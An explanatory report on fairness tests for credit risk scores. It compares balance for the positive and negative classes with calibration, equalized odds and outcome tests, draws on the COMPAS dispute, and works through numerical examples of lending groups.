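# Balance for the positive and negative classes in lending: equal average scores as a test of fairness

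## Credit scores, cutoffs and comparisons between groups

Balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class are two tests of whether a risk score is fair to different groups. In lending, a score passes the first test if people who default have the same average score in every group, and it passes the second if the same is true of people who repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) named the tests in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, during a dispute about criminal courts. Some writers on fair lending instead compare groups by the average scores of their accepted and rejected applicants, which is a separate test.

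### From application to score

Before credit scoring, an underwriter read each application and judged it from experience, sometimes using the lender's own rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) defines credit scoring as any automated statistical system that measures a borrower's risk relative to other borrowers and expresses it as one number.

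The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for examining credit card lenders, explains how a lender builds such a system. The modeller starts with a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 "good" ones and 1,000 "bad" ones, plus about 750 rejected applicants. Lenders define "bad" differently, but for customers with strong credit it usually means a payment at least 90 days late, a written-off debt, or a public record such as a bankruptcy. The modeller then looks for facts that distinguish good accounts from bad ones, such as past payment record, current debts or years with the same employer. Each answer earns points, which add up to the applicant's score. The law prohibits using some facts in the model, including race.

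A points total ranks applicants by risk but doesn't show how often they default. To find the default rate for a given total, the lender looks up how often past borrowers with that total defaulted. The FDIC warns that the same credit bureau score corresponds to different odds of default in different banks' portfolios, even where it still ranks borrowers correctly.

Scales also differ in direction. Most US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score usually makes it easier to get a loan, according to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The fairness literature mostly uses probabilities. From here on, a score is the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that an applicant will default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

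### From score to decision or price

The simplest way for a lender to use a score is to set a cutoff and reject every application that scores above it. A lower cutoff prevents more defaults but also rejects more applicants who would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *l* on one that defaults. Lending to someone with score *s* then earns (1 − *s*)*g* − *sl* on average, which is positive as long as *s* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 30 and a loss of 70, the break-even score is 0.3.

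Real figures are more complicated. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), a study of what fairness rules cost lenders, puts the return on a repaid loan at about 27 cents per euro. It assumes that 55% of defaults ultimately cost the lender nothing and 10% cost it the whole loan. Lenders also count marketing and service costs, and some send applicants near the cutoff to a human reviewer.

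A score can also set the price of a loan. Lenders first used scoring to accept or reject applicants and later to set interest rates as well, according to the Federal Reserve Board. In risk-based pricing, as the industry calls this, riskier borrowers get credit but pay more for it. Experian's *What Is Risk-Based Pricing?*, a consumer guide from one of the three big US credit bureaus, puts the average rate on new-car loans in the first quarter of 2026 at 4.55% for borrowers in the best score band and 16.01% for those in the worst. Lenders set different cutoffs. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, gives the example of one car lender that offers lower rates above 680 on its scale and another that does so above 720. US rules distinguish between refusing credit and offering it on worse terms. The FTC, a US consumer protection agency, tells lenders to send one kind of notice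 when they deny credit because of a credit report and another when they grant it on less favorable terms for that reason.

Average scores are worth comparing as well as refusals because lenders can use scores to set interest rates. A reliable borrower whose risk score is too high may get the loan but pay too much interest every month. A count of wrongful refusals leaves this borrower out, while an average score reflects the error, though only roughly, since interest rates need not rise in proportion to the score.

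### Base rates, calibration and two kinds of error

The positive class is everyone who defaults, or would default if they got the loan, and the negative class is everyone who repays, or would repay. "Positive" is used here as in medical testing, where a positive result is usually bad news.

A group's *base rate* is the share of its applicants who belong to the positive class. If 80 of 1,000 applicants under 25 would default, that group's base rate is 8%. Default rates vary widely between loan books, from 4% at a British lender to 33% at a Benelux lender in the seven credit data sets that Kozodoi and colleagues used.

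*Calibration within groups* means that in each group, a fraction *s* of the people with score *s* default. If 100 applicants from each of two groups score 0.2, 20 should default in each group. If 15 default in one and 25 in the other, the score is still right for the 200 people together, but it overstates the risk in the first group and understates it in the second. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write the condition as P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*, where *Y* = 1 means that a person is in the positive class, *S* is the score and *A* is the group. The average score of a group's applicants therefore equals the group's base rate.

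The *false rejection rate* is the share of repayers whom the lender rejects. If 900 people in a group would repay and the lender rejects 90 of them, the rate is 10%. The *false approval rate* is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. If 100 people in the group would default and the lender approves 40 of them, the rate is 40%. The lender's decisions satisfy *equalized odds* when each of the two rates is the same in every group.

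Both errors hurt applicants. As Kozodoi and colleagues point out, someone who would have repaid but is refused misses a chance to get ahead, while someone who is approved and defaults ends up in debt and finds later credit harder to get. The second error usually costs the lender more. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) includes a test on consumer credit data in which a standard classifier that gave both errors equal weight labelled every defaulter a safe borrower, a false approval rate of 100%. Another classifier, which took the unequal costs into account, still labelled 64% of them safe.

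Each of the two error rates describes how the lender treated people with the same outcome, such as those who repaid, while calibration concerns the outcomes of people with the same score.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Papers on credit differ in which outcome they call positive. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* and *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of how well credit models detect defaulters at different income levels, both treat default as the positive outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues treat repayment as positive. Their score is the probability of repayment, and their lender accepts applicants above the cutoff. Benger and Ligett also code repayment as 1 when they discuss credit scores. The choice does not affect who gets a loan, but it swaps the positive and negative classes, and with them false positives and false negatives.

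| What happens | Name if default is positive | Name if repayment is positive |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses a repayer | False positive | False negative |
| The lender approves a defaulter | False negative | False positive |
| Defaulters have equal average scores across groups | Balance for the positive class | Balance for the negative class |
| Repayers have equal average scores across groups | Balance for the negative class | Balance for the positive class |

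A reader who misses the switch will think that a finding about creditworthy people whom lenders rejected is about bad loans. This report uses the names in the middle column from here on, even for results from papers that use the other convention. "False rejection" and "false approval" mean the same thing under both conventions.

### The COMPAS dispute

The argument that produced the balance conditions began in May 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, checked who was in trouble with the law again within two years, and counted any score of 5 or more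 as "higher risk". Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45%) had such a score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among people who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. In lending terms, Black defendants had the higher false rejection rate and white defendants had the higher false approval rate.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a given score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data and found that this was about right. For instance, among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the white and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended. The reanalysis also confirmed the gap in errors that ProPublica had found.

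Other critics attacked the reporting itself. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a US courts journal, blamed faulty statistics and data analysis and concluded that ProPublica had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. The data did contain at least one mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that a processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, which depend much less on how many reoffenders the sample contains, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

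Both sides' figures were sound. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, hoped at first that a better score could satisfy both sides. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said in ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. After working through the data with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, he decided that a better score could not do this. Three other groups of researchers independently reached similar conclusions.

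ProPublica's error rates depended on where its reporters drew the line between low and higher risk. When they counted only the top band of scores as high risk, the ratio of Black to white false positive rates grew from about two to about three. Average scores do not depend on a cutoff, so Kleinberg and colleagues used them instead of risk labels to restate ProPublica's complaint as a failure of balance for the positive class and for the negative class. They restated Northpointe's defence as calibration within groups, and proved that no score can meet all three conditions unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

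"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" uses criminal risk scores, online advertising and medical tests as its examples. It mentions lending only once, alongside hiring and school admissions, in a list of other fields where the same questions arise. Its definitions carry over easily to credit, with default replacing a new arrest as the predicted outcome.

### An example with two groups

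For example, a lender might have two groups of applicants, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. The lender's model gives every applicant a score of either 0.1 or 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so one in ten of the people who score 0.1 would default, and half of those who score 0.5 would. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

| | Applicants with score 0.1 | Applicants with score 0.5 | Defaulters | Base rate |
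|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 750 | 250 | 75 + 125 = 200 | 20% |
| Group B | 250 | 750 | 25 + 375 = 400 | 40% |

The cutoff is 0.3 for everyone, so the lender approves the applicants who score 0.1 and refuses those who score 0.5.

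## Equal average scores for defaulters and for repayers

Everyone who scores 0.5 in this example has the same chance of defaulting and is refused a loan, whichever group they belong to. The balance conditions instead compare people by whether they would repay a loan. Testing the lender's model for balance means dividing each group's 1,000 applicants into those who would default and those who would repay, then calculating the average score of each part.

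### The two conditions

Let *S* be an applicant's score, *G* the applicant's group and *Y* the outcome, with *Y* = 1 for default and *Y* = 0 for repayment. E[*S* | *Y* = 1, *G*] then means the average score of the defaulters in group *G*. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, write each condition as an equation between two such averages:

- Balance for the positive class: E[*S* | *Y* = 1, *G* = A] = E[*S* | *Y* = 1, *G* = B]
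- Balance for the negative class: E[*S* | *Y* = 0, *G* = A] = E[*S* | *Y* = 0, *G* = B]

In group A, 75 defaulters score 0.1 and 125 score 0.5. Their scores add up to 7.5 + 62.5 = 70, and dividing by the 200 defaulters gives an average of 0.35. The other averages come from the same calculation.

| | Defaulters scoring 0.1 | Defaulters scoring 0.5 | Defaulters' average | Repayers scoring 0.1 | Repayers scoring 0.5 | Repayers' average |
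|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | 125 | 0.35 | 675 | 125 | 0.1625 |
| Group B | 25 | 375 | 0.475 | 225 | 375 | 0.35 |

The model fails both tests. On average, defaulters in group B score 0.125 higher than defaulters in group A, and repayers in group B score 0.1875 higher than repayers in group A. Repayers in group B have an average score of 0.35, the same as defaulters in group A.

A model can also pass one test and fail the other. If it gave every defaulter a score of 0.5, it would satisfy balance for the positive class even if repayers' average scores differed between the two groups.

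Two averages from real data almost never match exactly, so an auditor needs some tolerance. Kleinberg and colleagues define an approximate version of each condition, in which one group's average must lie within a small percentage of the other's. In relative terms, group B's average is 2.15 times group A's for repayers and 1.36 times group A's for defaulters. The verdict can depend on whether the auditor uses a ratio or a difference when most scores are low, as they are in a loan book with few defaults. For example, averages of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but one is double the other.

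### What an imbalance means for borrowers

The gap among repayers is easier to object to than the gap among defaulters. Group B's repayers would pay back their loans just as group A's would, but the model rates them as about twice as risky. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The higher average arises because the model cannot distinguish the 375 repayers in group B who score 0.5 from the 375 defaulters with the same score, and a much larger share of repayers is in that position in group B than in group A.

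The gap among defaulters is harder to judge. Group A's defaulters look safer than group B's, so they get credit more easily, and someone in group B could reasonably complain that this is unfair. But default hurts the borrower too, so a low risk score is not clearly an advantage to a defaulter.

When a lender uses scores to set interest rates, a group's average score directly affects what its members pay. Suppose the lender approved everyone and charged 5% interest plus 2 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. Borrowers who score 0.1 would pay 7%, and those who score 0.5 would pay 15%. Repayers would pay an average of 8.25% in group A and 12% in group B, or $825 and $1,200 in interest on $10,000 borrowed for a year. The false rejection rate would still be zero in both groups, because the lender approved everyone.

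If a lender sets rates in bands instead, the gap also depends on how many people in each group fall on either side of a band's edge.

In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023), Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann of the German credit bureau SCHUFA give risk-based pricing as one reason to compare groups over the whole range of scores. Another is that sometimes one organization produces the score and others make the decisions, as with COMPAS, so whoever tests the score may not know the final decisions.

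High interest rates can also change who defaults. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) warn in their survey of fairness measures, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, that an unfair model may charge a deserving applicant such a high rate that she becomes very likely to default. A test of balance would miss this harm because she would count as a defaulter and her high score would look correct.

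### Equal averages over all applicants

Balance is easy to confuse with a simpler requirement, that the average score across all applicants be the same in groups A and B. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this requirement as a version of *statistical parity*, the idea that a model should give each group the same results overall, whatever its members later do. In the example, the groups' overall averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the model fails this test as well.

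A group's average score depends on its base rate *μ*, the share of its members who default. If defaulters average *y* and repayers average *x*, the group's average is *μy* + (1 − *μ*)*x*, which equals *x* + *μ*(*y* − *x*). For group A, this gives 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.1625 = 0.2.

A model that satisfies both balance conditions might have an average score of 0.4 for defaulters and 0.2 for repayers in each group. The overall average would then be 0.24 in group A and 0.28 in group B, because group B has a higher share of defaulters. When base rates differ, a balanced score can have the same overall average in both groups only if defaulters and repayers have the same average score, which makes the model of little use to a lender.

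Balance also differs from a comparison of accepted or rejected applicants, which groups people by the lender's decision instead of by whether they would repay the loan.

### Average scores as averages of error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues describe balance as a generalization of equal false positive and false negative rates. The link is easiest to see for one person. An applicant who scores 0.35 would be refused at every cutoff below 0.35 and approved at every cutoff from 0.35 up. If the lender picked its cutoff at random between 0 and 1, the chance of refusal would be 35%. A person's score is therefore the share of possible cutoffs at which the lender would refuse them.

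Averaging this over the repayers in a group gives their average score on one side and, on the other, the group's false rejection rate, averaged over all cutoffs. If FR(*t*) is that rate at cutoff *t*, then

E[*S* | *Y* = 0, *G*] = ∫₀¹ FR(*t*) d*t*,

where the integral is the average over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. The same reasoning for defaulters gives the average share of defaulters refused, which is one minus the average false approval rate, FA(*t*):

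E[*S* | *Y* = 1, *G*] = 1 − ∫₀¹ FA(*t*) d*t*.

The example has only two scores, 0.1 and 0.5, so the error rates change only at those cutoffs. The lender refuses everyone if the cutoff is below 0.1 and approves everyone if it is 0.5 or above. At any cutoff in between, including the 0.3 it uses, the lender refuses only those who score 0.5.

| Cutoff | False rejection, A | False rejection, B | False approval, A | False approval, B |
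|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From 0.1 to just below 0.5 | 15.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 or above | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all cutoffs | 16.25% | 35% | 65% | 52.5% |

The three ranges cover 10%, 40% and 50% of the possible cutoffs. For group A, the average false rejection rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.4 × 15.6% = 16.25%, which matches the repayers' average score of 0.1625. The group's average false approval rate is 65%, which is one minus the defaulters' average score of 0.35. Group B's rates match its average scores of 0.35 and 0.475 in the same way.

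### Equalized odds and balance

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds at about the same time as Kleinberg and colleagues introduced balance. A prediction satisfies equalized odds if it is statistically independent of group membership among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no lending decision, this means that false rejection rates and false approval rates are each equal across groups. The paper also proposed a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people with the desirable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in each group, so false rejection rates must be equal.

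Equalized odds is much more demanding when applied to the score itself rather than to the lender's decisions. Defaulters must then have the same distribution of scores in each group, so that the same share of them scores below 0.1, below 0.2 and so on, and the same must hold for repayers. Hardt and colleagues point out that any cutoff then produces decisions that satisfy equalized odds. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) calls this property threshold invariant equalized odds, because it does not depend on where the lender sets its cutoff.

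A score with this property is always balanced. If the two groups' false rejection rates match at every cutoff, their averages over all cutoffs also match, and those averages equal the repayers' average scores. The same argument applies to defaulters.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions of scores. Equal error rates at a single cutoff don't guarantee equal averages either. If every repayer scores 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in another, a cutoff of 0.3 refuses none of them, but their average scores still differ. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require equal error rates only at the one cutoff that a lender uses, without requiring equal average scores. They prove that calibrated scores can meet this requirement even when base rates differ, provided the data predict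 default well enough.

Surveys tend to group these conditions together. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list equalized odds and both balance conditions under "separation", a family of tests that compare groups among people with the same outcome. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) uses the same heading. The label covers both a condition on the whole distribution of scores and the much weaker condition that two averages match.

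### Generalized error rates

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, restate balance in terms of error rates that need no cutoff. Their *generalized false positive rate* is the average score of the negative class, E[*S* | *Y* = 0, *G*]. Their *generalized false negative rate* is the average of one minus the score in the positive class, E[1 − *S* | *Y* = 1, *G*]. In lending, the first is a generalized false rejection rate and the second a generalized false approval rate. The false rejection rate is 0.1625 for group A and 0.35 for group B, and the false approval rate is 0.65 for A and 0.525 for B, the same figures as in the last row of the table above.

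If the lender refused applicants by lottery, each with a probability equal to their score, it would on average refuse 16.25% of the repayers in group A and 35% of those in group B.

When a model gives only scores of 0 and 1, the score is the same as the decision. Garg and colleagues explain that the generalized rates are then ordinary error rates. In the example, replacing each score with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval would give group A's repayers an average of 0.156, which is their false rejection rate at the lender's cutoff.

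The term "equalized odds" has two meanings in this literature. Pleiss and colleagues use it for a model whose generalized rates are both equal across groups, which is the same as satisfying both balance conditions. Hardt and colleagues require the score's whole distribution to match across groups, among defaulters and among repayers. A claim that a credit score meets equalized odds could mean either, and only the second guarantees equal error rates at the lender's cutoff.

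### How equal averages can hide unequal errors

Take two more groups, C and D. All the defaulters in group C score 0.5. In group D, half of the defaulters score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both sets of defaulters average 0.5, so the score satisfies balance for the positive class.

With a cutoff of 0.3, the lender refuses every defaulter in group C but approves half of those in group D. With a cutoff of 0.6, it approves every defaulter in group C and still half of those in group D. Group D's false approval rate is 50 percentage points higher than group C's at cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.5, and 50 points lower between 0.5 and 0.8. The ranges are equally wide, so the gaps cancel out in the average.

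Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the size of the gap over all cutoffs and ignoring its direction. For groups C and D the average is 30 points, because the gap is 50 points at 60% of cutoffs and zero at the rest. They prove that this measure equals the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of scores, the smallest average change in score that would make one set match the other. Here each group C defaulter's score would have to change by 0.3, down to 0.2 or up to 0.8.

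They also prove that the difference in average scores can never be larger than this distance. An imbalance therefore proves that error rates differ at some cutoffs, and it sets a minimum for how much they differ on average. Balance does not prove that error rates are equal at any particular cutoff.

How much this matters depends on whether one group is worse off at every cutoff. Becker and colleagues found that this was the case in the COMPAS data, where the gaps in both error rates between Black and white defendants all pointed the same way, so nothing cancelled. In their tests on a small German credit data set, a model that used the applicant's sex disadvantaged women at nearly every cutoff. When they removed sex from the model, the average gap among defaulters fell to 2.5 points, with 62% of it coming from cutoffs that favored women and 38% from cutoffs that favored men. About three quarters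 of that gap would cancel if gaps in opposite directions offset each other. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, but the result shows that the direction can change within a single credit model.

*Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of bias measures for hiring tools, describes two groups of candidates whose scores both average 50. The first group's scores are close to 50, and the second group's are widely spread. The ratio of the averages is 1 however much the spreads differ, but a larger share of the first group passes when the pass mark is low.

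Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, make the same objection about credit. Groups with equal average scores can still differ in the spread of their scores, the number of extreme scores, and how many people fall on each side of a cutoff. Lenders also move their cutoffs when they have more money to lend or want to take less risk. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook therefore train their credit model to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome, instead of the difference in averages. They caution that a smaller distance still does not guarantee a particular result at any one cutoff.

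### People close to the cutoff

Two groups can have nearly equal average scores but very different approval rates if many people score close to the cutoff. If all the repayers in one group score 0.29 and all those in another score 0.31, the averages differ by only 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.3, the lender approves all the repayers in one group and refuses all those in the other.

A group's average score can also change without changing the lender's decisions. If the model in the main example gave 0.9 instead of 0.5 to the 375 repayers whom the lender refuses in group B, the group's average for repayers would rise from 0.35 to 0.6. The scores would no longer be calibrated, but the lender would still refuse the same applicants.

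Averaging over every cutoff can also make a gap look smaller than it is in practice. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, argue that only the cutoffs an organization might actually use should count. Their argument is about equal approval rates, but it applies equally well to balance. In the main example, the false rejection rates differ by 46.9 points at every cutoff from 0.1 to just below 0.5. The average scores differ by only 0.1875, because the average includes the cutoffs at which the lender would refuse everyone or approve everyone. The problem is worse in a loan book with few defaults, where scores tend to be low. If nobody scores above 0.2, the averages can't differ by more than 0.2, even if the lender's cutoff rejects everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

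Error rates over a realistic range of cutoffs are more informative than average scores for a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions. The case for averages is stronger when a lender approves most applicants and uses the score to set the price of each loan, since every part of the scale then affects what somebody pays.

### The scale and the mix of applicants

Average scores also depend on the scale. Squaring every score keeps applicants in the same order, so a lender that also squares its cutoff makes the same decisions. But the defaulters in groups C and D, whose average scores were both 0.5, would now average 0.25 and 0.34. Becker and colleagues warn that a company could stretch or compress parts of its scale to hide a disparity. They propose a second measure that weights each cutoff by how many people have scores there, so that it depends only on how the model ranks applicants. The warning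 applies mainly to points scales such as 300 to 850, where the numbers have no fixed meaning. When scores are calibrated probabilities, a company cannot stretch the scale without making the probabilities wrong.

Even a probability that is right for every applicant can produce an imbalance, because the averages depend on who applies. Suppose another 500 people from group B applied, each with a score of 0.1, and a tenth of them would default. The average score of the group's repayers would fall from 0.35 to 0.24, even though the model would be the same and every earlier applicant would have the same score and receive the same treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this general difficulty the problem of *infra-marginality*. They argue that when groups differ in how risk is distributed among their members, we should expect an accurate model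 to produce unequal error rates.

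## Average scores among accepted and rejected applicants

A lender has an applicant's score when it decides on the application, but it learns only later whether the applicant repays. Comparing the average scores of approved and refused applicants is therefore much easier than testing for balance. At least one introduction for fair-lending specialists presents this comparison as the test for balance.

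### Balance as explained to fair-lending specialists

*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Solutions to the Problems* (Schmidt and Stephens, 2019) explains Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness conditions to readers of a consumer finance law journal. Schmidt and Stephens work for a consultancy that advises on statistics, law and regulatory compliance.

They start from the usual definition, in which the negative class is the people who do not default, but their next sentence applies the condition to people "predicted not to default", and the one after that to people who receive a loan. They write that balance for the negative class requires men and women who get loans to have the same average predicted chance of default, perhaps 5%. They likewise shift the positive class from people who default to people the lender rejects. In their example of a model that fails, rejected Hispanic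 applicants have an average predicted risk of 25% and rejected non-Hispanic white applicants 35%.

This version compares groups on their *accepted average*, the average score of the applicants the lender approves, and their *rejected average*, the average score of those it refuses. It classifies applicants by the lender's decision instead of by whether they repay.

Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, put people in the positive class only if they "truly possess the property" that the score predicts. Their model only sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score, without a cutoff or a decision. Schmidt and Stephens describe it as a model that assigns people to the positive and negative classes, which may be how the lender's decision came into their explanation.

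The change matters because, if the scores are calibrated, most of the people in this supposed test of the positive class belong to the negative class. By the paper's own figures, rejected Hispanic applicants have an average risk of 25%, so 75% of them would have repaid, as would 65% of rejected white applicants.

The mismatch is smaller among approved applicants, because 95% of them repay if their average risk is 5%. But their average score leaves out every repayer the lender rejected. In the example of groups A and B, the lender rejected 125 of group A's 800 repayers and 375 of group B's 600.

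### Passing one test and failing the other

The lender in that example approves everyone who scores 0.1 and refuses everyone who scores 0.5. Accepted applicants therefore have the same average score in every group, and so do rejected applicants, but both balance conditions fail.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repayers' average | 0.1625 | 0.35 |
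| Defaulters' average | 0.35 | 0.475 |

The reverse can happen too. Groups E and F have 1,000 applicants each and base rates of 20% and 40%. In both groups, 40% of defaulters score 0.2 and 60% score 0.6, while 80% of repayers score 0.1 and 20% score 0.6. Defaulters average 0.44 and repayers 0.2 in each group, so the score is balanced. The cutoff is again 0.3.

| | Repayers scoring 0.1 | Defaulters scoring 0.2 | Repayers scoring 0.6 | Defaulters scoring 0.6 | Accepted average |
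|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 640 | 80 | 160 | 120 | 80/720 = 0.111 |
| Group F | 480 | 160 | 120 | 240 | 80/640 = 0.125 |

The average scores of accepted applicants differ between the groups because defaulters make up a larger share of those accepted in group F. The average among rejected applicants is 0.6 in both groups only because every applicant above the cutoff has a score of 0.6.

The scores in this example are not calibrated, because nobody who scores 0.1 defaults and everybody who scores 0.2 does. Some miscalibration is unavoidable here, as the next section shows.

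### The same gap can point in opposite directions

The two tests can also give opposite results about which group is worse off. Suppose the average score is 25% for Hispanic defaulters and 35% for white defaulters. Hispanic defaulters would then look safer and find it easier to get credit. If these are instead the average scores of refused applicants, they suggest that the lender is stricter with Hispanic applicants, because it turns them away at lower levels of risk.

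A gap in average risk scores also has opposite implications among repayers and among approved applicants. If women who repay have a higher average score than men who repay, the model rates reliable women as riskier, on average, than reliable men. Among approved applicants, a higher average for women may mean that the lender is accepting more risk from women than from men. An auditor who confused the two comparisons could advise a lender to correct a gap in the wrong direction.

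### Accepted averages as default rates

If scores are calibrated within groups, a group's accepted average equals the default rate among its approved loans. Benger and Ligett derive the general result, which takes two steps. The accepted average is each score multiplied by the share of approved applicants who have it:

E[*S* | approved, *G*] = Σ *s* · P(*S* = *s* | approved, *G*).

Calibration makes *s* equal to the default rate at that score, so the sum becomes

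Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G*) · P(*S* = *s* | approved, *G*) = P(*Y* = 1 | approved, *G*).

The same reasoning shows that the average score among rejected applicants equals the share of them who would have defaulted. The second step of this reasoning assumes that the lender decides on the score alone, or on the score and the group. If an underwriter also looks at payslips and approves only the more reliable applicants among those with a score of 0.3, fewer than 30% of those approved will default.

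With calibrated scores, Schmidt and Stephens's version of balance is therefore *predictive parity*, which requires the default rate among approved applicants to be the same in every group, and the default rate among refused applicants to be as well. Some authors use the term when only one of the two rates must match. Predictive parity belongs to a family of tests called *sufficiency*, which compare the outcomes of people who received the same score or decision, while balance for the positive and negative classes belongs to the *separation* family.

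*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) reports that Northpointe replied to ProPublica that equal predictive values were the appropriate standard and that COMPAS met it. A lender that reports equal average scores among accepted and rejected applicants as "balance" is using Northpointe's defence, but describing it with the term for the kind of fairness ProPublica said COMPAS lacked.

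Schmidt and Stephens also report Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but the theorem does not apply to the version of balance that Schmidt and Stephens describe. Groups A and B have different base rates, and their scores are calibrated but do not predict perfectly. Even so, the two groups have the same average score among accepted applicants and the same average among rejected applicants.

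A group's base rate is its approval rate times the default rate among approved applicants, plus its refusal rate times the default rate among refused applicants. For group A this is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4. If both default rates match across groups, as they do here, the difference in base rates has to come entirely from the approval rates, which are 75% for group A and 25% for group B, so a lender with calibrated scores can't also equalize approval rates.

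### Becker's outcome test

Economists were comparing the default rates of approved borrowers long before the literature on algorithmic fairness. The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes how it applies to loans. Becker argued that even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, those who get loans should repay as often as white borrowers if the lender treats everyone alike. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender is probably approving only exceptionally creditworthy minority applicants.

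The outcome test is appealing because it needs only the repayment records of approved loans, so the researcher doesn't have to know everything the lender knew. A researcher comparing approval rates has to adjust for income, debts and every other legitimate reason for a refusal, and the comparison can mislead if the data lack one of them.

The test came up in a 1990s dispute over American mortgages. Studies of refusals suggested that lenders discriminated against minority applicants, and critics replied that default rates would explain the refusals. Hannan of the Federal Reserve studied a large set of government-insured mortgages and found no evidence that loans to minority borrowers performed better. *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, objected that studies of defaults omit the most important cases, the applications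 that lenders denied.

The argument still has supporters. *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, a commentary from the think tank R Street, proposes that a group has effectively faced a higher credit standard only if its risk-adjusted default rate is lower than another group's.

### Infra-marginality

The main weakness of the outcome test is that a lender can apply one cutoff to everybody and still end up with different default rates across groups. The cutoff sets the highest risk the lender will accept, but the default rate is an average over all approved borrowers, most of whom may be far below that limit. Economists call borrowers close to the limit *marginal* and those well below it *infra-marginal*, and the outcome test mixes the two.

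Suppose that, in the main example, the 250 accepted applicants in group B scored 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a fifth of them would default. The lender still applies a cutoff of 0.3 to both groups, but accepted applicants now average 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender holds group A to a stricter standard.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes a bank that approves everyone who is at least 90% likely to repay. Of its borrowers, 95% of those who are white and 99% of those who are Black repay. Here the outcome test would suggest discrimination against the opposite group, Black applicants, although the bank used the same rule for everyone.

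Average scores among rejected applicants have the same weakness. Schmidt and Stephens's figures of 25% and 35% could come from a lender that applies a single cutoff of 20% to everyone. All the rejected Hispanic applicants might score 25%, while half of the rejected white applicants score 25% and the other half 45%.

Calibration does not prevent any of this, because one group may still have more people just below the cutoff while another has more far below it. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, applying a cutoff to calibrated scores generally does not produce equal predictive values. The predictive values are equal in the original example of groups A and B only because there is a single score on each side of the cutoff.

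One response is to compare profits, as *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) does in its audit of an online lending platform. If a lender sets interest rates to match each borrower's risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable even when the groups default at different rates. This assumes the lender wants the same return on every loan, but some lenders demand a higher return from riskier borrowers.

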